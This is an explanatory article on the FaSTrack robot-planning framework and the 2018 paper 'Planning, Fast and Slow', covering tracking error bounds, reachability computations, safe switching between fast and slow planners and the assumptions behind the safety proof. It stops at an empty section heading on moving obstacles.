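# "Planning, Fast and Slow": Sylvia Herbert and colleagues' framework for safe real-time trajectory planning

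## How FaSTrack bounds the distance between a robot and its plan

*Planning, Fast and Slow* is a robotics paper about moving a robot quickly through an unmapped space without hitting anything. David Fridovich-Keil, Sylvia Herbert and Jaime Fisac wrote it as equal first authors, with Sampada Deglurkar and Claire Tomlin. All five were then at the University of California, Berkeley, and they published it at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation in May 2018. It extends FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking), a method introduced by Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017). FaSTrack gives an advance guarantee of the maximum distance a robot can stray from the path it is following. The 2018 paper lets the robot switch between planners with different top speeds, and so with different limits on straying, while it is moving and still discovering obstacles. The title alludes to Daniel Kahneman's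 *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but a "faster" planner in this work has a higher top speed and does not necessarily compute any sooner.

### Why a safe-looking path can end in a collision

A robot in an unknown environment has to replan whenever its sensors detect something new. To do this in real time, planning algorithms use a simplified model of how the robot moves. A common algorithm, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), samples random points in the free space and joins them with straight segments until a chain of segments reaches the goal. Real vehicles have momentum and cannot turn the sharp corners where the segments meet. In the blog post *FaSTrack*, Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin give the example of a cyclist following a line that a pedestrian traced on the ground. The line runs straight toward a tree and turns away at a right angle at the last moment. The pedestrian could turn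 that sharply, but the cyclist can't and hits the tree.

Planning with a realistic model of the vehicle would rule such paths out, but for most vehicles it takes far too long to do on the move. So roboticists usually plan with the crude model and treat obstacles as somewhat larger than they are. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that the operator almost always picks this margin by rule of thumb. A generous margin prevents many collisions but doesn't guarantee safety, because nobody has shown that the robot will stay within it. If the margin is too large, it also closes gaps that the robot could have used. FaSTrack also enlarges the obstacles, but it calculates the margin.

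### Two models of one machine

The *tracking model* is the detailed description of the real robot's motion. Its state $s$ collects whatever matters for the dynamics (position, velocity, perhaps tilt), and it evolves as

$$\dot s = f(s, u_s, d),$$

where $u_s$ is the robot's control input and $d$ a disturbance such as wind. Both have known limits. The *planning model* is the simplified description used to plan quickly, $\dot p = h(p, u_p)$. In the 2018 paper it is a point that moves at up to a fixed speed in each dimension. A *planner* is then a planning algorithm together with its planning model. Even RRT, which contains no notion of time, fits this scheme: one simply sends the point along the segments at a chosen speed. The planning model has no wind in it. All the wind sits on the tracking side, so the planning algorithm can be an ordinary one that makes no allowance for disturbances.

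What matters for safety is the gap between the two, the *relative state*

$$r = s - Qp, \qquad \dot r = g(r, u_s, u_p, d).$$

The matrix $Q$ pads $p$ with zeros so that the moving point's position is subtracted from the robot's. The robot's velocity and tilt, which the moving point does not have, stay in $r$ unchanged.

The right-hand side of the second equation contains no absolute position or obstacles. A quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) that lags half a metre behind its plan has the same tracking problem in a warehouse as in a forest. The computationally intensive part of FaSTrack therefore needs no map. An engineer runs it once, offline, for a given pair of models, and the result holds wherever both models are valid.

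### A chase against the worst opponent

To find the largest possible gap, Herbert and colleagues set up a pursuit-evasion game. The tracking model chases the planning model. One player picks the robot's controls and wants the distance small, while the opponent picks both the motion of the point and the wind, and wants it large. Let $\ell(r)$ be the distance between robot and point. The value function of the game is the worst tracking error over a time horizon $T$ when both sides play as well as they can:

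$$V(r,T)=\sup_{\text{point, wind}}\ \inf_{\text{robot}}\ \max_{t\in[0,T]} \ell\big(r(t)\big).$$

The opponent may react to what the robot is doing at each instant but may not foresee what it will do later.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that computes which states a system can reach or stay in against worst-case opposition, supplies $V$. In discrete form the procedure is not hard to follow. Lay a grid over the relative states and start with $V_0 = \ell$, since over no time at all the worst error is the present one. Then lengthen the horizon one small step at a time:

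$$V_{k+1}(r)=\max\Big\{\ell(r),\ \min_{u_s}\max_{u_p,\,d} V_k\big(r+g(r,u_s,u_p,d)\,\Delta t\big)\Big\}.$$

At each grid point, the new value is the larger of the current error and the worst future error. As the steps shrink, this update becomes the partial differential equation that gives the method its name. If the robot is agile enough to keep up with the point, the values eventually settle at a function $V_\infty(r)$ that holds for all time. Otherwise they keep growing, which the user can often fix by choosing a slower planning model. The journal version of *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) also handles the case where the values don't settle, using a bound that widens over time.

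The worst error over the whole future can never be smaller than the worst error over the part that begins a minute from now. So as long as the robot plays its best control, $V_\infty$ cannot rise along its motion, and a robot that starts in a level set $\{r : V_\infty(r)\le c\}$ stays in it forever. Each level set is a *controlled invariant set*, a set of relative states that the robot can always remain in, whatever the planner and the disturbances do within their limits. The useful one is the smallest that is not empty, with $c=\min_r V_\infty(r)$. Its projection onto position is the *tracking error bound* (TEB), the guaranteed largest distance between robot and plan. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) points out that the bound covers error from both the wind and the planned manoeuvres that the robot cannot perform.

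The same computation yields the *safety controller*. The gradient $\nabla V_\infty$ gives the direction in which things get worse, and the controller picks the input that resists this most strongly:

$$u_s^*=\arg\min_{u_s}\max_{u_p,\,d}\nabla V_\infty(r)\cdot g(r,u_s,u_p,d).$$

In flight, the robot looks up the safety controller's output in a table. It has to follow that output only at the edge of the invariant set. Further inside, it can use any controller, such as one that saves fuel, although in the 2018 paper the safety controller runs all the time.

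The framework first accounts for obstacles at this stage. The robot senses nearby obstacles and enlarges each one by the TEB in all directions (a Minkowski sum). The planner then looks for a path that keeps its point outside the enlarged obstacles. Because the robot stays within the TEB of the point, it does not touch the real obstacles. The robot compares its own state with the point's, looks up its control, moves, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal.

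### The bound in one dimension

For a robot on a line one can find the set and the bound with school mechanics. Let the robot have velocity $v$ and any acceleration $u$ between $-a$ and $a$. The plan is a point with any velocity $w$ between $-b$ and $b$, which it can change instantly. With $r$ now standing for the relative position alone,

$$\dot r = v - w, \qquad \dot v = u.$$

Suppose the point runs left at full speed for a long time. A robot that is to stay within any fixed distance of it must sooner or later be moving left at about $b$ as well. Let the point reverse at that moment. The robot accelerates to the right as hard as it can, but it needs a time $2b/a$ to get from $-b$ to $+b$. Over that time the relative velocity shrinks steadily from $2b$ to zero, so the relative position shifts by

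$$\tfrac12\cdot 2b\cdot\frac{2b}{a}=\frac{2b^2}{a}.$$

No controller can avoid this swing, so any range of relative positions the robot stays within must be at least as long as the swing. The error at one end or the other is therefore at least $b^2/a$.

The robot can achieve exactly $b^2/a$ if it centres the swing on zero. Take a robot at relative position $r$ with velocity $v$, and let the point flee to the left. The robot brakes at $a$ until it too moves left at $b$, and in the meantime $r$ grows by $(v+b)^2/2a$. To keep the total within $b^2/a$, and to satisfy the mirror-image condition on the other side, it needs

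$$-\frac{b^2}{a}+\frac{(v-b)^2}{2a}\ \le\ r\ \le\ \frac{b^2}{a}-\frac{(v+b)^2}{2a}.$$

These are two parabolas in the plane of relative position and velocity, and the controlled invariant set is the region between them. They meet at two corners, where $r=b^2/a$ with $v=-b$ and where $r=-b^2/a$ with $v=b$, so the half-width of the set, which is the TEB, is $b^2/a$. Full acceleration to the left keeps the state from crossing the right-hand edge, because the quantity $r+(v+b)^2/2a$ then changes at the rate $(v-w)-(v+b)=-(w+b)$, which is never positive because $w$ is never below $-b$. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use the same system as their running example and plot the closed-form set together with the one computed on a grid.

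Disturbances fit in easily. A velocity disturbance of up to $d_v$ acts as if the point were faster, and an acceleration disturbance of up to $d_a$ takes away part of the robot's authority. The half-width becomes

$$\frac{(b+d_v)^2}{a-d_a},$$

provided that $a$ exceeds $d_a$. If it does not, there is no bound at all.

The corners of the set also show that a robot following a point moving left should trail it by the full $b^2/a$, because the robot needs that much room in case the point reverses. A robot at rest must be within $b^2/2a$ of the point, which is half the bound, so being inside the TEB in position alone is not enough.

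A more obvious controller, which only accelerates the robot until its velocity matches the point's, can exceed the bound of $b^2/a$. If the robot starts at rest on the point and the point moves left, the robot is $b^2/2a$ behind by the time it matches the point's velocity. When the point reverses, the relative position shifts by $2b^2/a$ before the robot matches it again, which leaves the robot $1.5\,b^2/a$ away on the other side. The point can then return to its old velocity, gently enough for the robot to match it throughout, and reverse sharply again. Each repetition adds another $2b^2/a$ in the same direction, so the distance grows without limit. The bound therefore depends on both the robot and its safety controller, and an engineer who takes the margin from FaSTrack but flies with another controller has no guarantee that it will hold.

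The following figures illustrate the formula and are not results from the paper. A quadrotor that can tilt by up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) can accelerate sideways at $a=g\tan(0.15)\approx 1.48$ m/s². Without disturbances, the TEB is 0.17 m for a planner with $b=0.5$ m/s and 0.67 m for one with $b=1$ m/s, so doubling the speed quadruples the margin. The speed-matching controller would have an error of 0.25 m after a single reversal, exceeding the 0.17 m bound. Wind of 0.1 m/s, entered as $d_v$, would raise that bound to 0.24 m.

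### A ten-dimensional quadrotor in simulation

Herbert and colleagues also tried the method on a richer model, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables: position and velocity in three dimensions, plus pitch, roll and their rates of change. The planner was an RRT whose point moved at up to 0.5 m/s in each dimension, and the wind could reach 0.1 m/s in each. The grid method cannot handle ten dimensions directly, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables and would reach about $10^{17}$ at 50 points per variable. But the relative dynamics split into three independent parts, two with four variables and one with two, so the researchers solved each part separately.

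The resulting bound was 0.81 m in each direction. With the simulation's 10-degree tilt limit and the same wind, the one-dimensional formula gives only about 0.21 m. The bound is probably larger because a commanded tilt in the larger model takes most of a second to build up, and the point keeps moving during that time.

In the simulation, the quadrotor crossed a space 24 m long with obstacles that a virtual sensor detected only within 2 m. The quadrotor stayed inside its box around the moving point, and the box never touched an obstacle. One cycle of planning and control took about 25 ms on average in unoptimised code on a desktop computer, including about 5 ms for the safety controller. The robot updated its control only every 100 ms, so the online computation was easily fast enough. The run is weaker evidence of safety, because the simulated robot followed the same model used to compute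 the bound.

The slow computations happen offline. Chen and colleagues later repeated the example with somewhat different settings and got a bound of about 0.9 m. The four-variable computations took about 12 hours on a laptop, and the two-variable one took about 15 seconds. A five-variable car model, which did not split into smaller systems, took about 23 hours on a desktop machine, and they regarded that as the limit of the grid method.

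### The price of assuming the worst

With 0.81 m on every side, the quadrotor will not enter a gap narrower than 1.62 m, however well it flies. Little of this caution comes from loose calculation. Bohn, Hess and Hohmann (2025), in *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation*, propose a rival way to compute such margins and are critical of FaSTrack on other grounds, yet they call it the least conservative method in the literature for a given pair of models. (A bound is *conservative* when it is larger than the errors that occur in practice, so that the robot rejects routes that would have been safe.)

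The bound is cautious because the game treats the planner as an opponent. To push the robot in the one-dimensional example to the edge of its bound, the point has to move at full speed in one direction and reverse just when the robot has matched its speed. Planning a route to a goal does not require this. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a car's error stayed below 0.05 while its safety controller was in control, against a bound of 0.065, and a quadrotor's error stayed below 0.45 m, where the bound was never less than 1.11 m.

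Herbert gives the same diagnosis on the web page *What is FaSTrack?*. The game assumes that the planner is trying to escape, when the real one is only searching for a path, and this makes the bound "overly conservative". The assumption also makes the method very general, since a bound that holds for every possible plan does not depend on the plan. In *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach*, Jeong, Gong and colleagues (2024), including Herbert, also attribute the often very conservative trajectories to FaSTrack's lack of assumptions about the planner.

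Herbert describes two remedies on her page. The first is a contract under which the planner and tracker would cooperate, so the adversarial assumption could be dropped. *Planning, Fast and Slow* uses the second, which Herbert calls simpler. It keeps the assumption but gives the robot several planners, so that the robot can use a fast planner with a wide margin in open space and switch to a slower one with a narrow margin near obstacles.

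## How the robot switches safely between faster and slower planners

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the robot a list of planners $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ in order of decreasing maximum speed. For each, FaSTrack supplies an invariant set $S_i$, a tracking error bound $\text{TEB}_i$ and a safety controller. Faster planners have larger TEBs, so the list also runs from the widest safety margin to the narrowest. To reach the goal as quickly as possible, the robot favours faster planners wherever their margins fit between the obstacles. *Meta-planning* builds one route from segments made by several planners and checks that every change of planner is safe.

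### What "fast" and "slow" mean

The planners differ in how fast the robot moves and how much room it needs. They all use the same path-finding algorithm, as Fridovich-Keil explains in his dissertation, *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), so a slow planner takes no longer to compute a path than a fast one. The algorithm has to run only once for a given pair of points, and after that only the collision check differs between planners. Every planner has the same kind of safety guarantee, so a slow one is no safer.

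This differs considerably from the psychology behind the title. In a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Nobel Prize winner discusses judgment and intuition* (2008), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described one system of thought that relies on perception, intuition and emotion, and another that uses controlled, effortful reasoning. Psychologists disagree about how literally to take this division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making in AI, accepts it as an organising metaphor but warns against treating the two systems as sharply separate modules.

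Like Kahneman's thinker, the robot goes fast by default and slows down where a mistake would be serious. On her page *What is FaSTrack?*, Herbert describes meta-planning as an attempt to mimic this switching. Unlike errors of intuition, which can come without warning, the robot's larger deviation from a fast planner's path has a known limit that the route already allows for. The closest thing in FaSTrack to slow deliberation is the offline computation, which ends before the robot moves and supports both the fast and slow planners.

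Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also cite work on metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, which lets an agent control its deliberations according to their costs and benefits, as *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* puts it. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) writes the problem as a choice of computation $c$: maximise the expected utility of the action that $c$ would recommend, minus the cost of carrying out $c$. The meta-planner solves a different problem. For segments of length $L_n$ flown at speeds $b_n$, it looks for a small total

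$$\sum_n \frac{L_n}{b_n}$$

among routes that keep the required clearance. The cost of thinking does not appear in this sum. The user sets a limit on planning time in advance, and the robot never decides whether a harder stretch deserves more of it.

The idea of using only a few distinct modes applies better to robots. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) found in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* that the best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how much effort it takes to choose between them. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, a follow-up by the same researchers, treats the number as a trade-off between flexibility and the effort of choosing. Each extra planner likewise adds a collision check wherever the faster ones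 fail, and each possible slowdown needs its own switching bound. Five planners, the number in Fridovich-Keil's simulation, allow ten different slowdowns, or four if the robot may only switch to the next slower planner.

### Speeding up and slowing down

The robot can switch to a faster planner without a special manoeuvre if the slower planner's invariant set lies inside the faster one's. In the one-dimensional example, the right-hand edge of the invariant set moves outward as the planner's speed $b$ increases, as long as the robot's velocity $v$ is below $b$. The left-hand edge mirrors it, so the sets are nested. A robot in the smaller set is therefore already in the larger one, and the faster planner's safety controller can take over. The new segment must still clear obstacles by the larger TEB, which the ordinary collision check verifies. Herbert and colleagues give the same rule in their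 blog post, but their example reverses the direction, switching from a large blue bound to a small red one.

Switching to a slower planner is harder because the robot may be 0.6 m from the fast planner's plan, and the slower planner's 0.17 m guarantee doesn't apply until the robot has moved closer. The large set's safety controller does not necessarily bring it closer.

So the engineer computes a second pursuit-evasion game offline. The robot now tries to enter the small set $S_j$, while the point on the plan, limited to the slower planner's speed, and the wind try to keep it out. For a time limit $T$, the *backward reachable tube* is

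$$\mathcal R_j(T)=\{r_0:\text{ the robot can force } r(t)\in S_j \text{ for some } t\le T\},$$

where $r_0$ is the relative state at the start of the switch. The computation begins with $S_j$ and works backwards in time. It stops at the first $T$ for which the tube covers the whole of $S_i$, the set the robot is coming from. Call this time $T_{i\to j}$. The *switching safety bound* is the projection of the tube onto position:

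$$\text{SSB}_{i\to j}=\operatorname{proj}_{\text{position}}\ \mathcal R_j(T_{i\to j}).$$

The tube also contains every state the robot passes through on the way. If the robot can be sure of arriving within three seconds, then after following the right controls for one second it can be sure of arriving within two. As with the TEB, the robot gets its controller from the gradient of the value function. It uses this controller until it is inside $S_j$, where the slower planner's own safety controller takes over.

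### Why the switching bound can be wider than the TEB

A robot can need more room to get closer to its plan. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues illustrate this with a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can turn only so sharply. Suppose the car circles a fixed point at its tightest turn, with radius $R$. It cannot stop or turn more sharply to spiral inward, and turning less sharply takes it outside the circle. To get nearer to the centre, it therefore has to leave the circle, swing round outside and come back in pointing at the centre.

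The car illustrates only the manoeuvre, not a complete switch, because with this turning radius it could pass through the centre but could not stay closer to it than $R$. Still, it shows why a collision check with the larger TEB may not cover a slowdown. The car would miss an obstacle just outside the circle while circling, but could hit it on the way in.

The computed SSB is usually larger than even this manoeuvre requires, because the tube contains every state from which the robot could reach $S_j$ in time, including states that no robot starting in $S_i$ would visit. For example, the tube may include a state far outside the large bound in which the robot is already moving inward quickly. An exact bound would keep only the states on trajectories that begin in $S_i$. Fridovich-Keil's dissertation plots both versions for the one-dimensional robot, and the computed set extends well beyond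 the exact one.

For a point-mass robot following a kinematic planner, meaning a planner whose point has a directly chosen velocity and no inertia, the exact bound is no larger than the old TEB. The one-dimensional robot shows why. Take a state in the large set, where

$$r+\frac{(v+b_i)^2}{2a}\le\frac{b_i^2}{a}.$$

The robot switches to a slower planner, whose point then moves left at $b_j<b_i$. While the robot brakes and reverses to match the point's velocity, $r$ grows by $(v+b_j)^2/2a$. This is less than the $(v+b_i)^2/2a$ already included in the large set, so the robot never crosses the old bound. (If the robot is already moving left faster than $b_j$, the gap is closing.) Unlike the Dubins car, a point mass can brake and reverse, so it doesn't need a detour. The paper's quadrotor model splits into three such systems, one per axis, so the researchers use $\text{SSB}_{i\to j}=\text{TEB}_i$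 in closed form.

### Building a route as a tree

Online, the meta-planner grows a tree of waypoints much as an RRT does. The root is the robot's starting position, where the tracking error is zero and the robot is therefore within every planner's TEB. When the robot discovers an obstacle in mid-flight, the meta-planner starts a new tree, rooted at the point the current plan will reach once the allowed computing time, typically less than a second, has passed. The robot is then sure to be within the TEB of its current segment, but perhaps not within any smaller one.

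The meta-planner then samples a random point $p$ and tries to connect it to the nearest waypoint $w$ in the tree. It starts with $\pi_1$, the fastest planner. If the segment from $w$ to $p$ passes too close to an obstacle for $\text{TEB}_1$, it tries $\pi_2$, and so on down the list. If every planner fails, it abandons $p$ and samples again.

If $\pi_k$ succeeds, the robot must be inside $S_k$ by the time it reaches $w$. Whether it can be depends on the earlier segments. Let $v$ now be the waypoint before $w$. The tree records that planner $\pi_i$ led to $v$ and planner $\pi_j$ led from $v$ to $w$, where a larger index means a slower planner. *Virtual backtracking* checks the segment from $v$ to $w$. The meta-planner revises a part of the route that the robot has yet to fly, so the robot does not go back.

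| Planners | What the meta-planner does |
|---|---|
| $k\le j$: the new segment is as fast as the preceding one, or faster | Adds $p$ at once |
| $k>j$ and $i\ge k$: the robot reaches $v$ already within $\text{TEB}_k$ | Replaces $\pi_j$ by $\pi_k$ between $v$ and $w$; no new check, because that segment was clear by the larger $\text{TEB}_j$ |
| $k>j$ and $i<k$: the robot may reach $v$ outside $\text{TEB}_k$ | Rechecks the segment from $v$ to $w$ with $\text{SSB}_{i\to k}$ |

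If the recheck succeeds, the robot will skip $\pi_j$ and fly from $v$ to $w$ at the speed of $\pi_k$, using that stretch to move from the larger bound into the smaller one. The meta-planner adds a second copy of $w$ to the tree, with a later arrival time, and attaches $p$ to it. The original $w$ stays, so routes that don't require slowing down there keep their faster segment.

If the recheck fails, the meta-planner can drop $p$ and sample another point. This is simple but may discard the only waypoint that leads through a gap. It can instead backtrack recursively, looking for a slower way to reach $v$ from $v$'s parent and repeating the check there, if necessary all the way to the root. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues write that the switch will always be possible if the robot reaches $v$ with $\pi_j$, since the next segment is clear by $\text{TEB}_j$. That holds when $\text{SSB}_{j\to k}$ is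 no larger than $\text{TEB}_j$, but for a robot like the Dubins car the segment would need another check.

The version in Fridovich-Keil's dissertation is more limited. It first tries to switch on the new segment itself, using the SSB there, and if that fails, it goes back one segment but no further. It also allows switches only between neighbouring planners in the list. This saves offline computation but misses some routes that the general algorithm could find.

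The algorithm can also avoid backtracking entirely by using $\text{SSB}_{i\to N}$ instead of $\text{TEB}_i$ in every collision check. Each segment then has enough room for the robot to slow down to the slowest planner. The drawback is that the robot must keep the wider margin even where no slowdown follows, which matters more the further the SSB exceeds the TEB.

For the point-mass quadrotor, the two are equal, so the substitution has no drawback and the recheck always succeeds. In the last case in the table, if $\pi_i$ is no faster than $\pi_j$, the segment from $v$ to $w$ is clear by $\text{TEB}_j$, which is at least as large as the required $\text{TEB}_i$. If $\pi_i$ is faster, the segment entered the tree through an earlier backtrack, which checked it with $\text{SSB}_{i\to j}=\text{TEB}_i$.

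Once a waypoint is near the goal, the meta-planner tries to connect it to the goal in the same way. After finding a complete route, it continues sampling until its time runs out, keeping the quickest route found so far. It skips a point if flying straight from the start to that point and then to the goal with the fastest planner would take longer than the best route, because no combination of planners could produce a quicker route through that point.

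### A route through a corridor

The following simple example is not one of the paper's tests. It uses the bounds from the one-dimensional formula, which are 0.67 m at 1 m/s and 0.17 m at 0.5 m/s. The robot is treated as a point, and its goal is 10 m away in a straight line along one axis. The tree divides this line into five 2 m segments. The third segment passes through a short corridor 1 m wide, whose ends are far enough from the waypoints that the other four segments have at least 0.67 m of clearance.

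The fast planner, $\pi_1$, needs about 1.35 m of width, so it cannot use the corridor. The slow planner, $\pi_2$, needs 0.34 m and could fly the whole route in 20 s. The meta-planner assigns $\pi_1$ to the first two segments and fails with it on the third, where $\pi_2$ succeeds. Since $i=j=1$ and $k=2$, it rechecks the second segment with $\text{SSB}_{1\to2}$, which is again 0.67 m for this robot, and the check passes. After the corridor, the robot can return to the fast planner immediately.

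| Segment | Planner | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 2 s |
| 2 | Slow, while the robot moves into the smaller bound | 4 s |
| 3 (corridor) | Slow | 4 s |
| 4 | Fast | 2 s |
| 5 | Fast | 2 s |
| **Total** | | **14 s** |

The robot saves 6 s compared with flying slowly throughout. It would save 8 s if it could enter the corridor straight from the fast planner, so switching safely adds 2 s. Further sampling may produce a waypoint closer to the corridor, which would reduce this delay. The route through the corridor takes 14 s, so a fast route around the obstacle is better if it is shorter than 14 m.

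If a robot's SSB exceeded its TEB, the same map could lead to a different plan. Suppose $\text{SSB}_{1\to2}$ were 0.80 m and a pillar stood 0.75 m from the second segment. The robot could safely pass the pillar using the fast planner, but it could not safely slow down beside it. Recursive backtracking would then make the robot fly the first segment slowly as well, and the route would take 16 s.

All of this assumes that the robot completes its transition within the second segment. Fridovich-Keil's dissertation includes an explicit check that the segment lasts at least as long as the transition time $T_{i\to j}$. The segment here lasts 4 s. If the point moves steadily along the line and there is no wind, the robot can get from anywhere in the large invariant set into the small one in about 1.2 s, by the same mechanics that gave $b^2/a$.

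The one-dimensional model, however, gives no finite transition time against a worst-case point. To catch up with a point moving away at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to exceed 0.5 m/s. If the point then reverses when the robot is almost inside the small set, the robot overshoots the set on the other side. It can avoid this only by closing the remaining gap more and more slowly, so it never reaches the set. A coarse grid computation might not reveal this problem. The robot can instead aim for a slightly larger level set of the slow planner's value function, which is also invariant and which it can reach in finite time. The corridor would then have to be clear by that set's width instead of 0.17 m, which it easily is, with about 0.33 m to spare on each side.

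## What the safety proof assumes

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues state their guarantee as Proposition 1: the robot can safely follow any plan that the meta-planner produces. They only outline the proof, since most of it follows from how the meta-planner builds its tree. It has three premises:

1. The robot stays within the TEB on each segment, and the segment clears known obstacles by at least the TEB.
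2. The robot stays within the SSB during each switch, and the segment where it switches clears known obstacles by at least the SSB.
3. When the robot detects a new obstacle, replanning succeeds in time for it to take up the new plan before it collides.

The meta-planner checks the clearances before it adds a point to the tree, but it has no such check for replanning, which concerns obstacles the robot has not yet seen.

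### The model, the wind and the robot's position

The TEB is proved for the tracking model, so it holds for the real robot only if that model is right. Herbert writes in *What is FaSTrack?* that the method assumes an essentially perfect model, with only bounded uncertainty in its parameters. She leaves open how to update the bound if the model's structure turns out to be wrong.

An engineer can treat small modelling errors as extra disturbance. If the robot's acceleration may differ from the model by up to 0.2 m/s², entering that difference as $d_a$ raises the illustrative bound at 1 m/s from 0.67 m to 0.78 m.

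Some errors are too large for this. The 2018 paper's quadrotor model has six state variables and lets the controller set the tilt directly, whereas a real quadrotor takes time to tilt. When the safety controller switches from full acceleration to the right to full acceleration to the left, the real robot briefly keeps accelerating to the right. The model's acceleration is then wrong by $2a$, and the bound exists only while $d_a$ is below $a$. Including the tilt in the tracking model, as in the ten-dimensional example, fixes this but requires more computation and a larger TEB. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that a TEB can allow for time delays, but their six-variable model omits the delay in tilting.

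The proof also requires an exact measurement of the robot's state. In the journal version of *FaSTrack*, Herbert and colleagues list perfect sensing among the assumptions they would like to relax. Suppose the robot's position estimate is wrong by up to 5 cm. If the error is constant, 5 cm of extra clearance is enough. If the error drifts, the estimated position moves relative to the plan as if wind were blowing, so the engineer also has to raise $d_v$ by the rate of drift. A sudden jump in the estimate is worse because it acts like a gust outside the assumed limits.

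The robot must also recognise obstacles correctly, since it can't enlarge one that its sensor has missed. Fridovich-Keil calls sensing and perception core challenges of autonomy and says his dissertation essentially ignores them. He mentions that trees and bushes along suburban streets routinely confuse the laser sensors of autonomous cars.

An engineer can assume stronger wind, but the required margin grows quickly. To allow for 0.5 m/s of wind, the 0.5 m/s planner would need a TEB of 0.67 m, as much as the 1 m/s planner needs in still air. It could then no longer plan paths through narrow gaps.

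### Whether a switch finishes in time

The published check on switches covers only clearance. It doesn't ensure that the robot is inside the smaller invariant set by the time the plan reaches $w$, the waypoint where the meta-planner starts relying on the smaller TEB.

The duration check in Fridovich-Keil's dissertation closes this gap. If the slower planner's point moves at $b_k$ and the transition takes $T_{i\to k}$, the segment before $w$ needs a length of

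$$L \ge b_k\,T_{i\to k}.$$

At 0.5 m/s, the plan covers 0.6 m during the transition time of about 1.2 s from the corridor example. On a 0.3 m segment, it would reach $w$ after 0.6 s, and the robot might need another 0.6 s to enter the smaller set. During that time, the robot could be outside the 0.17 m margin that the meta-planner used to check the next segment. It might still avoid a collision, because the earlier check also keeps a box of 0.67 m around $w$ clear, but the proof does not rule one out without the duration check.

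A new obstacle may also appear while the robot is still switching. The software then can't build the new tree on the usual assumption that the robot is within the TEB of its current segment. It has to use the SSB, the only bound that holds until the transition is over.

### How the robot gets out of trouble

If a search fails, "Planning, Fast and Slow" relies on the fact that a geometric planner "can always reverse or stop". The planner models the robot as a point without inertia, which can halt at once or go back the way it came. The robot itself can't halt at once, but the TEB already covers its overshoot. The path behind the point was clear of obstacles by at least the TEB when the robot flew it, and still is if the obstacles are static. So failing to find a new route delays the robot without endangering it.

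This works only if the robot sees the obstacle early enough. Let $E$ be the TEB in one dimension, $b$ the planner's speed and $\tau$ the time for replanning. The sensor is on the robot, and the point on the plan may be $E$ ahead of it. While the meta-planner computes, the point moves on by up to $b\tau$. Even if it then stops, the robot may overshoot it by $E$. The sensor therefore needs a range of

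$$R = 2E + b\tau = \frac{2b^2}{a} + b\tau,$$

which is the full width of the TEB plus the distance that the plan advances. With one second to replan and the illustrative bounds from the one-dimensional formula, this comes to about 2.35 m at 1 m/s and 0.84 m at 0.5 m/s. These are distances along each axis. A sensor with a circular range in the horizontal plane also has to cover the corners of the square, which at 1 m/s takes about 3.3 m.

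Sensing therefore limits the robot's speed even in open space. Solving the formula for $b$ gives

$$b_{\max}=\frac a4\left(\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{8R}{a}}-\tau\right).$$

A sensing range of 2 m along each axis permits a top speed of about 0.9 m/s, and 5 m permits about 1.6 m/s. With a range of 2.35 m, cutting the replanning time from 1 s to 0.1 s raises the top speed only from 1 m/s to about 1.3 m/s, because the TEB takes up most of the range. A robot that can see only 1 m ahead has to leave the 1 m/s planner out of its list.

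Herbert and colleagues require only one TEB plus the distance the plan covers in a planning step, but they measure from the point on the plan. The two rules agree for a sensor on the robot, because the robot can be up to one TEB from that point. One of their own simulations didn't meet this requirement. The quadrotor had a TEB of about 0.9 m, so it needed to detect obstacles at least 1.8 m away, but its sensing range was 1.5 m. It still reached its goal without a collision because its actual error stayed below the bound.

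### Plans that cannot stop

A planning model with a fixed forward speed cannot stop or reverse. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues restrict the 2018 paper to geometric planners for ease of explanation and say that the method extends to more complex planning models. The bounds do extend to those models, but the ability to stop or reverse does not necessarily.

The safety proof depends on the plan being able to stop, whether or not the robot can. A fixed-wing aircraft could in principle follow a planned point that stops by circling it, if the TEB were wide enough to contain the circle. An engineer who finds that margin too wide might plan with a Dubins car model instead, since its curved paths are easier for the aircraft to follow. But a Dubins car moving at constant speed can enter a dead end too narrow to turn around in, where replanning can't prevent a collision.

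Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018) address this case in *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*. They require every state on a planned trajectory to have a path to either the goal or the starting state, "home", through space that the robot already knows to be free, with clearance for the TEB. They call such a state *viable*. A trajectory can be free of collisions as far as the robot has seen and still fail this test.

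The algorithm builds a graph of sampled states that the plan can safely reach from home, and a smaller graph of those from which it has also found a safe way back home or on to the goal. When it finds a way back from one state, it adds that state and all the states that led there to the smaller graph, since each can use the same route. The robot only follows trajectories in the smaller graph, so it has a known route home throughout as it flies to unvisited states and observes more of its surroundings.

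The proof proceeds one plan at a time. If the current plan ends in a loop through home, the robot can keep flying that loop while it looks for a better plan, so it never has to accept a plan that doesn't return home. The proof assumes that the robot starts with a safe loop and that free space stays free, which requires static obstacles and exact sensing. If the robot can find the goal by exploring this way, the probability that it does approaches 1 as the running time goes to infinity.

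That is a weak guarantee about speed, and the researchers don't claim that the method finds short routes. In their simulated example, a quadrotor followed a Dubins car's path toward a goal directly ahead, with a narrow dead end just beyond the range of its sensor. A planner that treated unknown space as free would probably have flown in and crashed. This one began with tight loops near home and eventually reached the goal by a longer route. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept. A geometric planner meets their condition almost automatically, because it can return home along the path already flown.

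### Obstacles that move

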